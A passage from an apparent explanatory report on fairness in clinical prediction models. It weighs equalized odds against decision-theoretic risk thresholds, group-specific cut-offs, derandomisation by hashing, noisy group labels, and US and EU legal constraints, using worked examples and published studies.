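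The meaning of "arbitrary" is also disputed. In their study of the care programme, Jain and colleagues follow the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who define a model as arbitrary only if it fails to serve the decision-maker's purposes. By this definition, a model that predicts about as well as any other cannot be arbitrary. Randomly reversing a prediction would not be arbitrary if the hospital's purpose is equal error rates, but it would be if the purpose is to find ill patients, so the disagreement is still about what the model is for.

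Disagreement between models could also decide who enters a lottery for scarce places. In the 2024 paper, Jain and colleagues trained 11 models on different samples of the same data about unemployed people in Switzerland. They gave places in a support programme to everyone selected by all the models, then drew lots among people selected by only some, with better odds for those selected by more models. With one type of model, the lottery allocated 32% of the places, and 64.1% of all places went to people who stayed unemployed for a year or more, compared with 64.3% without a lottery. Someone who lost the draw would at least have an explanation for being in it, because the evidence about her was ambiguous. The scheme is not designed to equalise error rates between groups.

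Patients may object to a random choice even when it doesn't reduce accuracy on average. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 358 American adults, each of whom considered one of eight tasks, including tumour detection and access to a preventive health plan. Participants compared ways to decide a case when two equally good models disagree. Across the tasks, they most preferred leaving the decision to a human expert and least preferred choosing at random. A random choice that overrules a model known to be more accurate would presumably be even less popular.

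## The objection that equal error rates are the wrong target in medicine

Some critics would reject equalized odds even if a hospital could achieve it without randomly changing predictions, because they think equal error rates are the wrong goal. They argue from decision theory that the best decision for a patient depends only on her own risk and on how harmful a false positive is compared with a false negative, so her group's error rate does not change what is best for her.

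### The risk above which a flag helps

Suppose again that a missed case does five times as much harm as a false alarm. If a patient's risk is p, the expected harm is 5p if she is not flagged and 1 − p if she is. Flagging her is therefore better when 5p > 1 − p, or when p is above 1/6 (about 17%). If a missed case does c times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + c).

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, give the general form, with a value u for each of the four possible results:

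threshold = (u_TN − u_FP) / [(u_TN − u_FP) + (u_TP − u_FN)]

The difference u_TN − u_FP is the harm that a false alarm does to a healthy patient, and u_TP − u_FN is what an ill patient gains from a flag. The formula does not depend on the patient's group, so if these harms and gains are the same in every group, the best threshold is too. But the threshold applies to the true risk, so the scores have to be calibrated in each group. If a model reported half the true risk for one group, a threshold of 1/6 on the score would be a threshold of 1/3 on the true risk, and many patients who would gain from a flag would not get one.

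Medical guidelines often use a risk threshold. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) uses 1.5% for diabetes screening, based on research suggesting that people above that risk typically benefit from a test. By the formula, a missed case of diabetes counts as much as about 66 needless tests.

### Why one threshold produces unequal error rates

In this example, two groups of 1,000 patients have calibrated scores. In group 1, 800 patients have a 10% risk and 200 have a 60% risk. In group 2, 500 have a 10% risk and 500 have a 30% risk. Each group has 200 ill patients, a base rate of 20%. With a threshold of 1/6, the hospital flags everyone at 30% or 60% and nobody at 10%.

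| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients flagged, of 1,000 | 200 | 500 |
| Ill patients flagged, of 200 | 120 (60%) | 150 (75%) |
| Healthy patients flagged, of 800 | 80 (10%) | 350 (about 44%) |
| Cost, with a missed case at 5 | 480 | 600 |

Both error rates differ between the groups, yet nobody could make a better decision for any of these patients from the scores alone. The gap comes from how risk is spread within each group: 80 of the ill patients in group 1 have low scores, compared with 50 in group 2. Unequal base rates, which drive the impossibility proof, play no part here. The model separates ill from healthy patients better in group 1, and its mistakes there do less harm, but an auditor who looked only at the true positive rates would conclude that it neglects that group.

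To satisfy equalized odds with the smallest expected loss, the hospital would have to bring group 1's rates to group 2's. It would flag 300 randomly chosen patients from the 800 at 10% risk. Of those 300, 30 would be ill and 270 healthy. Each flag avoids an expected loss of 0.5 and adds one of 0.9, so the loss in group 1 rises from 480 to 600. Group 2 gains nothing.

The hospital could also satisfy equal opportunity by lowering group 2's true positive rate to 60%, withholding the flag from 100 of the group's 500 patients at 30% risk. This adds 80 to the total weighted error, compared with 120 for raising group 1's rate to 75%, so a program that minimises weighted error would choose it. But it is no more attractive, because the 100 patients have almost twice the risk at which a flag starts to help, and 30 of them would be ill.

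The effect also appears with real scores. Coots, Linn and colleagues, in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, applied a lung cancer risk model to data from the National Lung Screening Trial, with a 2% risk as the threshold for a CT scan. They then calculated the thresholds that would miss about 15% of cases in every group.

| Group | Cases missed at a 2% threshold | Threshold that misses about 15% |
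| --- | --- | --- |
| Hispanic | 44% | 1.1% |
| Asian | 28% | 1.3% |
| White | 13% | 2.1% |
| Black | 10% | 2.3% |

Equalising the error rates would find many more of the cancers in Hispanic and Asian people, but by scanning people whose risk is too low for them to expect a benefit, some of whom would then have invasive biopsies. It would also deny scans to some Black people with a risk above 2%, although Black men have the highest rate of lung cancer among American men.

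How many people this would harm depends on whether 2% is the right threshold. In *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024) take 1.5% as the threshold used in Britain and the United States. At that threshold, part of the extra screening for Hispanic and Asian people would be justified without appealing to error rates.

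Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, asked when a model that predicts as well as its inputs allow would have equal error rates across groups. They examined six patterns of difference between groups and found that equal error rates were guaranteed in only one, where the disease looks the same in every group but differs in frequency, and only if the model does not use group membership. Such a model is less well calibrated because it ignores that the same symptoms are more likely to mean illness in the group where the disease is more common.

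### Statin guidelines and equalized odds

American guidelines recommend that doctors consider a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, when a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack, a stroke or death from coronary heart disease is above 7.5%, and consider high-intensity treatment when it is above 20%. Three of the researchers behind the 2022 paper had earlier tested whether a model with equalized odds could be used with these thresholds. They divided 25,619 people from six long-running studies into four groups by sex and by whether they were Black. They compared an ordinary model with a version recalibrated separately for each group, and with versions penalized during training for unequal error rates at the two thresholds. They preferred this penalty to post-processing because they expected it to give a better trade-off between calibration and equal error rates.

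The equalized odds model ranked patients almost as well as the ordinary one, and at the 7.5% treatment threshold the standard deviation of false positive rates across groups fell from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points. However, its scores no longer matched patients' real risk, as the guidelines assume they do. Over all patients, a score of 7.5% corresponded to a real risk of about 4%, and a score of 20% to a real risk of about 44%. A doctor who followed the guidelines would therefore offer statins to people whose risk was below even the 5% at which the guidelines start to call it borderline, and would withhold high-intensity treatment until the risk was more than twice the recommended level. The estimate at 20% is rough because the test set had only 2,562 people and few of them were at high risk, but even the low end of its confidence interval (33% to 54%) is well above 20%.

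Recalibrating each group separately almost removed the overall error at the 7.5% threshold, but it nearly doubled the spread of false negative rates, from 2.0 to 3.8 points. Errors also remained at the 20% threshold, where the ordinary model overstated the risk for Black men by about 3 points and the recalibrated one understated it by about 7. The researchers suggest that the recalibration sample, another 2,562 people, may have been too small. A hospital that wants to recalibrate for a minority group may have fewer patients than that.

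The 2022 study by Pfohl and colleagues asked the same question with a much larger source, American insurance claims for people aged 40 to 75. Again the researchers applied the equalized odds penalty in training. They judged the models by net benefit, which in its standard form counts the ill patients a rule treats and subtracts the healthy ones, weighted by the harm that the threshold implies:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / number of patients

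With t = 1/6, the weight on a false positive is 1/5. For statins, the researchers adapted the formula to the drugs' estimated effect, a 27.5% reduction in risk over ten years.

A mild penalty for differences in error rates reduced net benefit little, if at all, and improved calibration, because the ordinary model had overestimated risk. Strong penalties lowered net benefit in every racial and ethnic group. Most of the loss came from distorted scores, which led to treatment at the wrong level of risk. Resetting the thresholds to allow for the distortion recovered most of the loss, but it also brought back the differences in error rates, at about their original size or larger. After this adjustment, no penalised model gave any group more net benefit than the ordinary model did.

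Neither statin study tested the randomised method. Post-processing would change the flags but not distort the scores, so the loss would come from treating patients below the threshold or leaving patients above it untreated. Pfohl and colleagues list this kind of adjustment among the ways equalized odds reduces benefit, but they measured only the version applied during training.

### Fairness penalties in three hospital databases

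The statin results might be specific to heart disease. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) studied a wider range of outcomes, including death in hospital, a long stay and readmission within 30 days. They used records of 198,644 patients from Stanford's hospitals, about 8.1 million from an insurance database and 26,170 from intensive care in Boston. Combining databases, outcomes and group definitions (race, sex or age) gave 25 prediction tasks. For each task they trained neural networks with six kinds of fairness penalty at ten strengths, so they too applied the constraint during training.

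As the penalties for equalized odds or equal opportunity grew, performance fell in every group, with few exceptions, and calibration within groups generally worsened. In predicting readmission, the strongest equal opportunity penalty left a larger gap between the sexes than no penalty did. The clearest improvement came from a penalty for demographic parity, a criterion with little clinical appeal. It raised the readmission model's area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) for Black patients at Stanford from 0.66 to 0.69. The researchers warn that their penalties may exaggerate the losses, since a method that imposes the requirement as a strict constraint might find better compromises.

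The same readmission model also illustrates a weakness in the decision argument. Before any penalty was applied, its area under the curve was 0.66 for Black patients and between 0.71 and 0.80 for the other groups, yet its scores were close to calibrated in every group. Calibration is a weak requirement, because giving every patient in a group that group's base rate satisfies it. If the hospital did that in group 2, it would flag all 1,000 patients, at a cost of 800 instead of 600. The threshold rule makes the best use of the scores the hospital has, but it does not show that one group's scores are poor. The 2022 paper concedes this limitation, which is a good reason to keep measuring error rates by group even if nobody equalises them.

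### A urinary infection calculator

Fairer error rates may also make no difference to patients. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, studied UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the chance of a urinary tract infection in feverish children under two. It recommends testing when the risk is 2% or more. Testing requires a urine sample, which at that age usually means an uncomfortable catheter. The 2018 version included whether the child was Black as a predictor. The 2022 version replaced race with a history of urinary infection and how long the fever had lasted. Its developers refitted the model without applying a fairness constraint during or after training.

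The revision cut the difference in sensitivity between Black and other children from 0.44 to 0.14. To test whether this helped the children, the researchers built a decision tree that ran from the choice to use a catheter, through the urine test and antibiotics, to the final outcome. They gave each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. Average expected utility was 0.9504 with the old version and 0.9499 with the new one. The gap in utility between the two groups narrowed from 0.015 to 0.007, but the change was not statistically significant.

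The share of children with a recommendation for a catheter barely changed overall, from 59% to 56%, but the recommendation changed for 77 of the 292 children in the test data. Of the 112 Black children, 27 gained a recommendation and 7 lost one. Of the 180 other children, 8 gained one and 35 lost one.

This is good evidence that the two measures can diverge, but weaker evidence that the revision did nothing for Black children. The utilities are based on what a family or insurer would pay, such as $900 for a basic emergency visit and $23.67 for inserting a catheter. A missed infection is therefore valued at the price of a second visit and some antibiotics, with nothing added for the child's pain or for lasting harm. The researchers also tuned the scale so that the tree's options would have equal expected utility at a 2% risk, and each version's expected utility depends partly on its own predicted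 risks. The sample is small, and the estimated gap in sensitivity for the old version had a standard deviation of 0.34, almost as large as the gap itself.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

The best reply to the decision argument is that scores are calibrated only to what the hospital recorded, which in the care-management case was spending rather than need.

A diagnosis, like spending, can be a flawed stand-in for illness. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a diabetes model on a national health survey that gave participants a blood test and also asked whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them. When trained only on doctors' diagnoses, the model underestimated the true rate of diabetes in every group, most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic people, who may have had fewer chances to be diagnosed. Including race as an input did not help. Without the blood tests, nobody could have seen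 the problem, because the model predicted diagnoses correctly.

Suppose the same happened in group 2, with doctors recording only half of the illness at every level of risk. The 500 patients with a score of 10% would really have a 20% risk, which is above the 1/6 threshold. The hospital would fail to flag any of them, and no calibration check based on the recorded diagnoses would reveal the error.

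Equalized odds would not help the 100 ill patients whom the hospital missed in group 2, though, because its error rates come from the same records. The recorded true positive rate in group 2 would still be 75%, and the correction would still add 300 flags in group 1 and leave group 2's predictions unchanged. Biased labels are therefore a reason to distrust calibration but not to prefer equal error rates. The remedy is a better outcome measure, such as the blood test.

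Selection can cause similar problems. Pfohl and colleagues (2025) consider records that leave out part of the population, for example because only some people came in for a test. If the chance of inclusion depends both on whether a person is ill and on their group or symptoms, a model that is ideal for the recorded patients can be miscalibrated for everyone else. The hospital cannot detect this from the records alone, so it has to make and defend an assumption about who is missing.

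A clinical standard can also be biased. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) discusses the usual scale for grading knee arthritis from X-rays, which was developed in the 1960s in a white British population. Black and poorer patients in the United States report more pain than others, and the grade explains little of the difference. Pierson and colleagues trained a model on patients' own reports of pain instead of the grade, and it accounted for much more of the difference. Using the model might make more Black patients eligible for surgery.

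Pierson's team thought the model might turn out to be less accurate for white patients, and Grote and Keeling assume for the sake of argument that it is. Equalized odds would then require the hospital to make the model less accurate for Black patients, the people it was built to help. Grote and Keeling would allow the uneven model as long as doctors' diagnoses with it are fair. They judge fairness by the doctor's final decision because doctors do not simply pass a prediction on. In an experiment on criminal justice, participants judged Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, a difference that equal error rates in the scores would not have prevented.

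### Screening and equal sensitivity

The case for equal sensitivity is strongest in screening, where a test is meant to miss very few cases. The developers of UTICalc, for example, aimed for a sensitivity of at least 95%. Anderson and colleagues chose equal opportunity as their prediction measure for this reason. A test that misses a larger share of one group's cases is failing at its main purpose for that group, and the gap is a reason to look for better predictors. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, a 2025 review, treats the choice of fairness measure as a policy decision because the trade-offs in screening differ from those in critical-care triage.

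This argument supports equal opportunity rather than equalized odds. It does not show why healthy people in every group should be equally likely to get a false alarm, or how to close the gap in sensitivity. Unlike lowering the threshold for one group, better information, such as the child's history of infection, can raise sensitivity while keeping the threshold that suits each patient.

The harm from equalising sensitivity also varies between diseases. In the diabetes example from Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, the 1.5% threshold is so low that it misses only 1.7% of cases among white people and under 0.1% among Asian people. Equalising these rates at 0.7% would mean testing white people above a risk of 0.9% and Asian people only above 2.5%. That seems hard to justify, since it would deny the test to many Asian people who would benefit from it in order to close a gap of less than two percentage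 points. In lung cancer, the gap is large enough that a policymaker might seriously consider equalising the rates.

### Treatments that have to be rationed

The decision argument assumes that the hospital can flag everyone above the threshold, which is nearly always true for statins or blood tests but not for donor kidneys or places on a care-management programme. Coots and colleagues report that in 2021 the average wait for a kidney from a deceased donor was five years, and that more than half of the candidates on the list were expected to die or leave it before getting a transplant. When a resource is scarce, how to distribute it between groups is a real question, and maximising the total benefit is only one answer.

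In a study outside medicine, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 144 Americans how to ration free rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing and go to jail. Black residents lived further away, so their rides cost more. Only 19% of respondents chose the allocation that kept the most people out of jail. The most popular option split the rides in proportion to each group's share of the population.

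Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues propose comparing groups by how well off they are after treatment instead of by error rates. Their "subgroup net benefit" adds the share of people who would stay free of the disease to the net benefit from treating the rest, weighted by how well the treatment works. A value of 1 means the disease places no burden on the group, and 0 means everyone has it and nobody gets treatment.

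One study tested the measure on British volunteers with a limit on lung scans. If the hospital could scan only 3% of people, the choice of thresholds for the most deprived fifth of the population changed that fifth's benefit by up to 4.2 units per 10,000 people, while total benefit varied by only 0.8. A health service could reasonably accept a loss of 0.8 in total benefit to help the most deprived fifth. In the same study, scanning a random 5% of people slightly narrowed the gaps between rich and poor, so a measure of the gaps alone would have counted it as an improvement, but it left every group worse off than no scanning.

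A care-management programme with limited places has good reason to consider groups when it allocates them, and a clinic that prescribes statins has much less. Some scores are used both to ration care and to guide treatment. Doctors use estimates of kidney function to rank patients for scarce transplants, and also to diagnose kidney disease and choose drugs. Older equations included race and gave higher estimates for Black patients, and critics said this pushed them down the transplant list. Many hospitals responded by applying the equation for white patients to everyone. According to Coots and colleagues, this typically made Black patients look sicker than they were, so it might have helped them get a kidney but could also have led to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. They would prefer policymakers to keep the estimate accurate and decide openly how to allocate kidneys.

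## Group-specific thresholds without randomisation

A hospital can want to correct a gap in error rates between groups and still reject randomisation. It usually has to give up exact equalized odds, because fixed thresholds match both error rates only where the groups' ROC curves meet. But a doctor can state the resulting rule in one sentence, and no patient goes unflagged while someone in the same group with a lower score is flagged. The hospital can set one threshold per group, tolerate a small gap, ask doctors to review doubtful cases, collect better data on the group for which the model performs worse, or combine these.

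### Equal sensitivity in New York's public hospitals

NYC Health + Hospitals, New York City's public hospital system, used separate thresholds for different groups and allowed some gap between their error rates. Mackin and colleagues examined two yes-or-no models in its electronic medical record, one predicting acute visits for asthma and the other unplanned readmissions. They compared false negative rates (the share of cases missed) across race and ethnicity, sex, language and insurance, then corrected each model only for the classification with the most bias. This was race and ethnicity for the asthma model and insurance for the readmission model.

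A correction counted as successful if it brought the gaps in false negative rates under 5 percentage points, lowered accuracy by less than 10%, and changed the alert rate by less than 20%. Of the two methods tested, threshold adjustment, which gives each subgroup its own cut-off to make the gaps as small as possible, met all three conditions, but reject option classification did not.

Reject option classification changes predictions for patients whose scores are close to the threshold. Despite its name, the method does not pass uncertain cases to a doctor. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (Wang and Singh, 2025) describes the version that Kamiran and colleagues proposed. Within a band around the threshold, everyone in the worse-served group gets the favourable result and everyone in the better-served group gets the unfavourable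 one. For example, if the threshold is 30%, the band runs from 25% to 35%, and an alert counts as favourable, the hospital flags worse-served patients above 25% and everyone else above 35%.

Reject option classification also produces a pair of group thresholds, but widening the band lowers one and raises the other by the same amount. Threshold adjustment can choose the same pair or any other, so on the same data a full search of thresholds will meet the three conditions whenever the band does, and sometimes when the band cannot. Race and insurance also divide patients into several subgroups, each of which may need its own threshold, while the band treats patients only as favoured or unfavoured. This probably explains much of the difference between the two methods in New York.

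The three conditions can conflict. Suppose groups A and B again each have 200 ill and 800 healthy patients, but the hospital now has scores. It could lower only B's threshold, or lower B's by less and raise A's slightly.

| | No correction | Lower B's threshold only | Move both thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's true and false positive rates | 80%, 10% | 80%, 10% | 74%, 7% |
| B's true and false positive rates | 60%, 20% | 76%, 36% | 70%, 28% |
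| Gap in sensitivity | 20 points | 4 points | 4 points |
| Gap in false positive rates | 10 points | 26 points | 21 points |
| Alerts, of 2,000 patients | 520 | 680 (+31%) | 568 (+9%) |
| Accuracy | 82% | 77.2% | 80.4% |

Lowering only B's threshold finds 32 more ill patients and leaves group A's predictions unchanged, but it exceeds the limit on alerts. Moving both thresholds stays within the limit, finding 20 more ill patients in B but missing 12 more in A. The limit, which is meant to protect staff time, therefore brings back some levelling down. Both corrections also more than double the gap in false positive rates, which none of the three conditions measures. A hospital that adopts them should also track false alarms by group.

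The accuracy condition gives little protection when the outcome is uncommon, because a model that flags nobody is then highly accurate.

Moving both thresholds is worthwhile for B in this example because it adds 3.2 false alarms for each extra ill patient found, and the hospital was willing to accept five. If B's scores were calibrated and the original threshold were already right, the extra flags would do more harm than good, as in the lung cancer example, so a hospital should check calibration by group before moving any threshold. The New York conditions concern only predictions, so meeting them is not evidence that patients with asthma had fewer emergencies.

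### Narrowing both gaps with fixed thresholds

Fixed thresholds can sometimes bring both error rates close to equal across groups. In *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026) trained models to detect stigmatising language in 754 clinical notes from a Boston hospital. Gender-expansive patients, such as transgender and nonbinary people, were the subject of 366 notes. A false positive here is an unobjectionable note that the model marks as stigmatising. Separate thresholds for the two groups cut the gap in false positive rates from 15.76 to 6.65 percentage points and also reduced the gap in true positive rates, while accuracy stayed at about 83%.

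The reported accuracies are consistent with a test set of 151 notes, a fifth of the total. If that set resembled the whole, it held about 28 notes on gender-expansive patients that contained no stigmatising language. A single note would then change that group's false positive rate by 3.6 points, and the remaining gap could amount to two notes.

The results also depended on the definition of the outcome. When Xue and colleagues stopped counting misgendering as stigmatising language, separate thresholds left gaps of only 2.98 percentage points in false positive rates and 0.65 in true positive rates, and accuracy rose to 88%.

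### Doctors' review and better data

A doctor's review can add information about the patient, which a random draw cannot. In the example, 160 patients in group B have scores between the original threshold and the lowest one in the table, and 32 of them are ill. Suppose a doctor reviews all 160 and correctly judges three quarters of the ill and three quarters of the healthy. The review adds 24 correct flags and 32 false alarms, without making predictions worse for group A. B's sensitivity rises to 72% and its false positive rate to 24%, both better than the 70% and 28% achieved by a lower threshold in the table.

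This option requires 160 reviews for every 1,000 patients in group B, and its benefit depends on doctors having information that the model lacks. In the care-management case, doctors corrected little of the disparity. A hospital that tries this option should measure the error rates of the final decisions, because a reviewer who always agrees with the model would leave the gap unchanged.

Better data can raise the ROC curve of the worse-served group, which adjusting thresholds cannot do. In *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease in diverse electronic health records*, Tran, Fu and colleagues (2025) combined better data with threshold adjustment at UCLA Health. Only 5.8% of the African American patients in their sample had a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, although population studies suggest a rate of 18.6% among African Americans over 65. The figures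 for white patients were 4.3% and 10%. A model trained on these records would learn to treat undiagnosed patients as healthy.

The researchers instead treated the disease status of undiagnosed patients as unknown. They gave some of these patients provisional labels until the share of cases in each racial or ethnic group approached the population estimate. After training, they chose a fixed cut-off for each group so that the share of patients flagged matched the share with a diagnosis or indirect evidence of the disease, such as related diagnoses and medication.

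Sensitivity was 77% to 81% across the four groups, compared with 39% to 53% for models trained on the recorded diagnoses. The new labels account for part of this gain, because a simpler version of the method with the same kind of group cut-offs did worse in three of the groups. Precision, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, was up to 11 points lower than for the better of the two ordinary models. The test used the same indirect evidence as a stand-in for true disease, so the number of flagged patients who really have Alzheimer's is unknown.

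### Replacing the draw with a fixed function of the record

A hospital that wants equalized odds without random draws might replace the random number with one computed from the patient's record. Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, proved lower and upper bounds on how closely a fixed rule can approximate a random one.

One way to avoid random draws is to use a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for that input. In the earlier example, a flagged patient in group A keeps the flag with probability 5/7. The hospital would hash each flagged patient's record to a number between 0 and 1 and remove the flag if the number is above 5/7. About two in seven would lose their flags, as before, but running the model again on the same record would give the same result.

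A rule without randomisation cannot closely imitate a randomised one when many patients look identical to it. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) explains that Cotter and colleagues' lower bound depends on how much probability is concentrated on single values. If 100 patients gave identical answers to a short questionnaire and the rule used nothing else, it would have to flag all of them or none, whereas a random draw could select 71 of them to flag. Full medical records are rarely identical, so this matters mainly for simple bedside scores.

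The prediction is also repeatable only until the patient's record changes. A new blood result changes the hash's input, which in effect randomises the patient again. The hospital could avoid this by hashing only the record number, which never changes. But if it used the same function for every model, the same patients would lose their flags each time.

Replacing the random draw with a hash doesn't give the doctor a clinical reason for removing a flag. She could now tell a patient that the flag disappeared because the hash of the patient's record came out above 5/7, but that has no more bearing on illness than a random number. Group A also loses as much accuracy as it did with the draw. The hospital does get the same answer on every run, and a reviewer can later reproduce each decision.

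Hashing can also lead to different decisions for similar patients, because a tiny difference between two records produces unrelated numbers. Sorting patients into bins and making one decision for each bin reduces this problem but involves a trade-off. In one experiment, using more bins improved group fairness but made decisions less orderly, according to a reviewer's report on the paper by Cotter and colleagues, published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019).

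*Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) proposes a hash that tends to put similar people in the same bucket. If two patients are 0.05 apart on a scale of difference from 0 to 1, they land in different buckets 5% of the time. An ordinary hash then gives each bucket a number, so patients in the same bucket with the same chance of a flag get the same result. This protects individual fairness, but in a hospital it might do more harm than scattered reversals, because a cluster of similar patients, such as older women with kidney disease, could lose their flags together for no medical reason.

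### When the patient's group is missing or wrong

Like the random draw, group-specific thresholds require the hospital to know each patient's group at the time of prediction. Tran and colleagues excluded 13,495 of 129,203 patients, about 10%, because their records lacked sex, race or ethnicity. Researchers can leave such patients out, but a hospital still has to decide whether to flag them. It could use a common threshold for them, but they would then get no correction.

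The recorded group may also be wrong. Xue and colleagues point out that the gender field for gender-expansive patients often holds the sex assigned at birth. They had to find these patients by searching the notes for keywords and then reading each candidate note, which would be hard to do for every new patient a model runs on.

Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, studied what happens when group labels are wrong in the data used to fit the randomised correction, but right when the hospital applies it. They proved that neither gap in error rates can end up larger than it was without the correction, provided that two conditions hold:

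- Among patients with the same true group and outcome, the model's prediction is unrelated to whether the group label is wrong.
- Among ill patients, and separately among healthy ones, the shares of wrong labels in the two groups add up to no more than 100%, and neither share is 100%.

Wrong group labels mix the two groups, so the model looks fairer than it is and the correction is too weak. Suppose that a fifth of the patients in each of groups A and B have the wrong group label in the fitting data. A's sensitivity then appears to be 76% instead of 80%, and B's 64% instead of 60%. Their false positive rates appear to be 12% and 18% instead of 10% and 20%. The hospital would let flagged patients in A keep their flags with probability 0.81 instead of 0.71. Group A would end up with a sensitivity of 67% and a false positive rate of 17%, while B stayed at 60% and 20%. The gap in sensitivity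 would fall from 20 points to 7 and the gap in false positive rates from 10 to 3, so the correction would still remove about two thirds of each gap.

The result is worse if the same share of group labels is wrong at prediction time, a case the theorem doesn't cover, with gaps of 11 and 5.5 points. Group B's results become slightly worse than with no correction, at 58.5% and 20.8%, because a fifth of its patients go through the random draw meant for A. Fixed thresholds carry the same risk, since a patient in B whose record wrongly puts her in A would face A's stricter threshold.

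Hospital records may well violate the first condition. Patients who visit often are likely to have more complete records, and a risk model is more likely to flag them, so errors in the group label would depend on the prediction. Awasthi and colleagues show that even a moderate violation can leave a larger gap than the original model had, and advise against using the method if a violation is likely.

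Some institutions infer the group instead. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which the RAND Corporation developed, estimates a person's race from surname and address. According to Wang and Singh, it performs poorly for people who change their surname after an interracial marriage, and fairness estimates based on it tend to be too favourable. They tested six bias-correction methods with inferred labels of varying accuracy, on two datasets common in fairness research and one from social media. With reasonably accurate labels, the corrected models were fairer than the best uncorrected one and had similar balanced accuracy. But Wang and Singh also cite earlier work in which inference models with 82% to 85% overall accuracy differed in how well their labels could be used to measure fairness, because they mislabelled different people.

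Using an inferred group is easier to justify in an audit than in a patient's care. A wrong guess in an audit slightly distorts an average, but in care the hospital would be applying a different threshold to a patient because of her surname.

### Using race or sex in a clinical tool under current law

The American rule under Section 1557 does not forbid the use of race or sex as an input, and it does not mention group-specific thresholds. Its section on decision support tools, 45 CFR § 92.210, is still in force, since a notice in the Federal Register (2026) does not list it among the provisions that the court voided.

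How the rule would apply to thresholds is clearest from a letter to health care providers, HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), which the office sent ten days before the change of administration. Several of its points bear on a hospital that adds race-specific thresholds to a model it bought:

- Because the duty to identify and reduce risk depends on a tool's inputs, a model without race would come under it, on account of race, once the hospital added the thresholds.
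- The office may consider whether the hospital customised the tool.
- It suggests testing whether a tool's output changes with the patient's race. With race-specific thresholds, it does so by design.
- It describes race as "more suspect" than age, which is more likely to have a clinical purpose.

The letter's main example is the older kidney equation. A hospital that keeps using it must make reasonable efforts to ensure that patients recorded as Black still get the referrals they would have had if recorded as non-Black. The same reasoning applied to thresholds would protect a patient in the better-served group who is not flagged but would have been flagged with the same score in the other group. The letter also lists review by a qualified professional among the acceptable ways to reduce risk, which supports sending doubtful cases to a doctor.

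Federal policy has since moved further against using race to equalise outcomes. When HHS ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI in July 2026, it argued that the old provisions had encouraged "racial balancing", and the director of its civil rights office said that HHS would not pressure hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". Intentional discrimination remains illegal, so hospitals now face less legal risk under Title VI for leaving a gap in error rates uncorrected, but probably more for using a threshold that openly depends on race. Such a threshold would be easiest to defend if it corrected a score that understates one group's risk, and harder to defend if its only purpose were to equalise error rates.

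Mackin and colleagues grouped patients by insurance for the readmission model. Insurance is not a characteristic that Section 1557 protects, although it is related to age, disability and race. A hospital can avoid most of the problem by reviewing every borderline patient regardless of group, or by improving the model, because it then needs group data only to measure the gaps.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans processing data on racial or ethnic origin, or on health, unless an exception applies. The ban does not cover sex, so a threshold that differs by sex raises fewer data-protection problems than one that differs by race. The AI Act of 2024 allowed developers of high-risk systems to process such sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but required them to delete the data once they had corrected the bias.

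The EU published an amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, in its Official Journal on July 24, 2026, and it took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The regulation extends the legal basis for some bias-detection work and postpones the duties on many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

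A permission to detect and correct bias suits a temporary audit better than group-specific thresholds, which require the hospital to know the group of every new patient for as long as it uses the model. The GDPR has a separate exception for medical diagnosis and care, which a hospital might rely on instead. But permission to process the data may not permit the hospital to treat patients differently. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers health care and prohibits less favourable treatment because of racial or ethnic origin. It allows member states to adopt measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to race, but a threshold set by one hospital may not qualify.

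## Accuracy costs measured on clinical data, and who bears them

Equalizing error rates between groups by changing a finished model's output makes the predictions worse for some patients. Several teams have measured the loss in accuracy on health records, but mostly as an average over all patients, which doesn't show whose predictions got worse.

### Who leaves opioid treatment

The most detailed evidence about separate groups comes from *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*. Methadone and similar medicines protect people with an opioid addiction from overdose, but many patients stop early, and clinics can afford to give only some of them extra counselling, reminders or help with transport. The researchers used 366,825 American records of outpatient treatment that ended between 2015 and 2019. They trained four kinds of model on 25 facts from each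 patient's admission to predict whether the patient would drop out and, separately, whether they would stay for more than 180 days.

Even the best model, gradient boosting, had an area under the ROC curve of only 0.69 for dropout. The dropout measure was also rough. It depended only on the clinic's stated reason for discharge, so it included a patient who dropped out after two years but not one who died in treatment.

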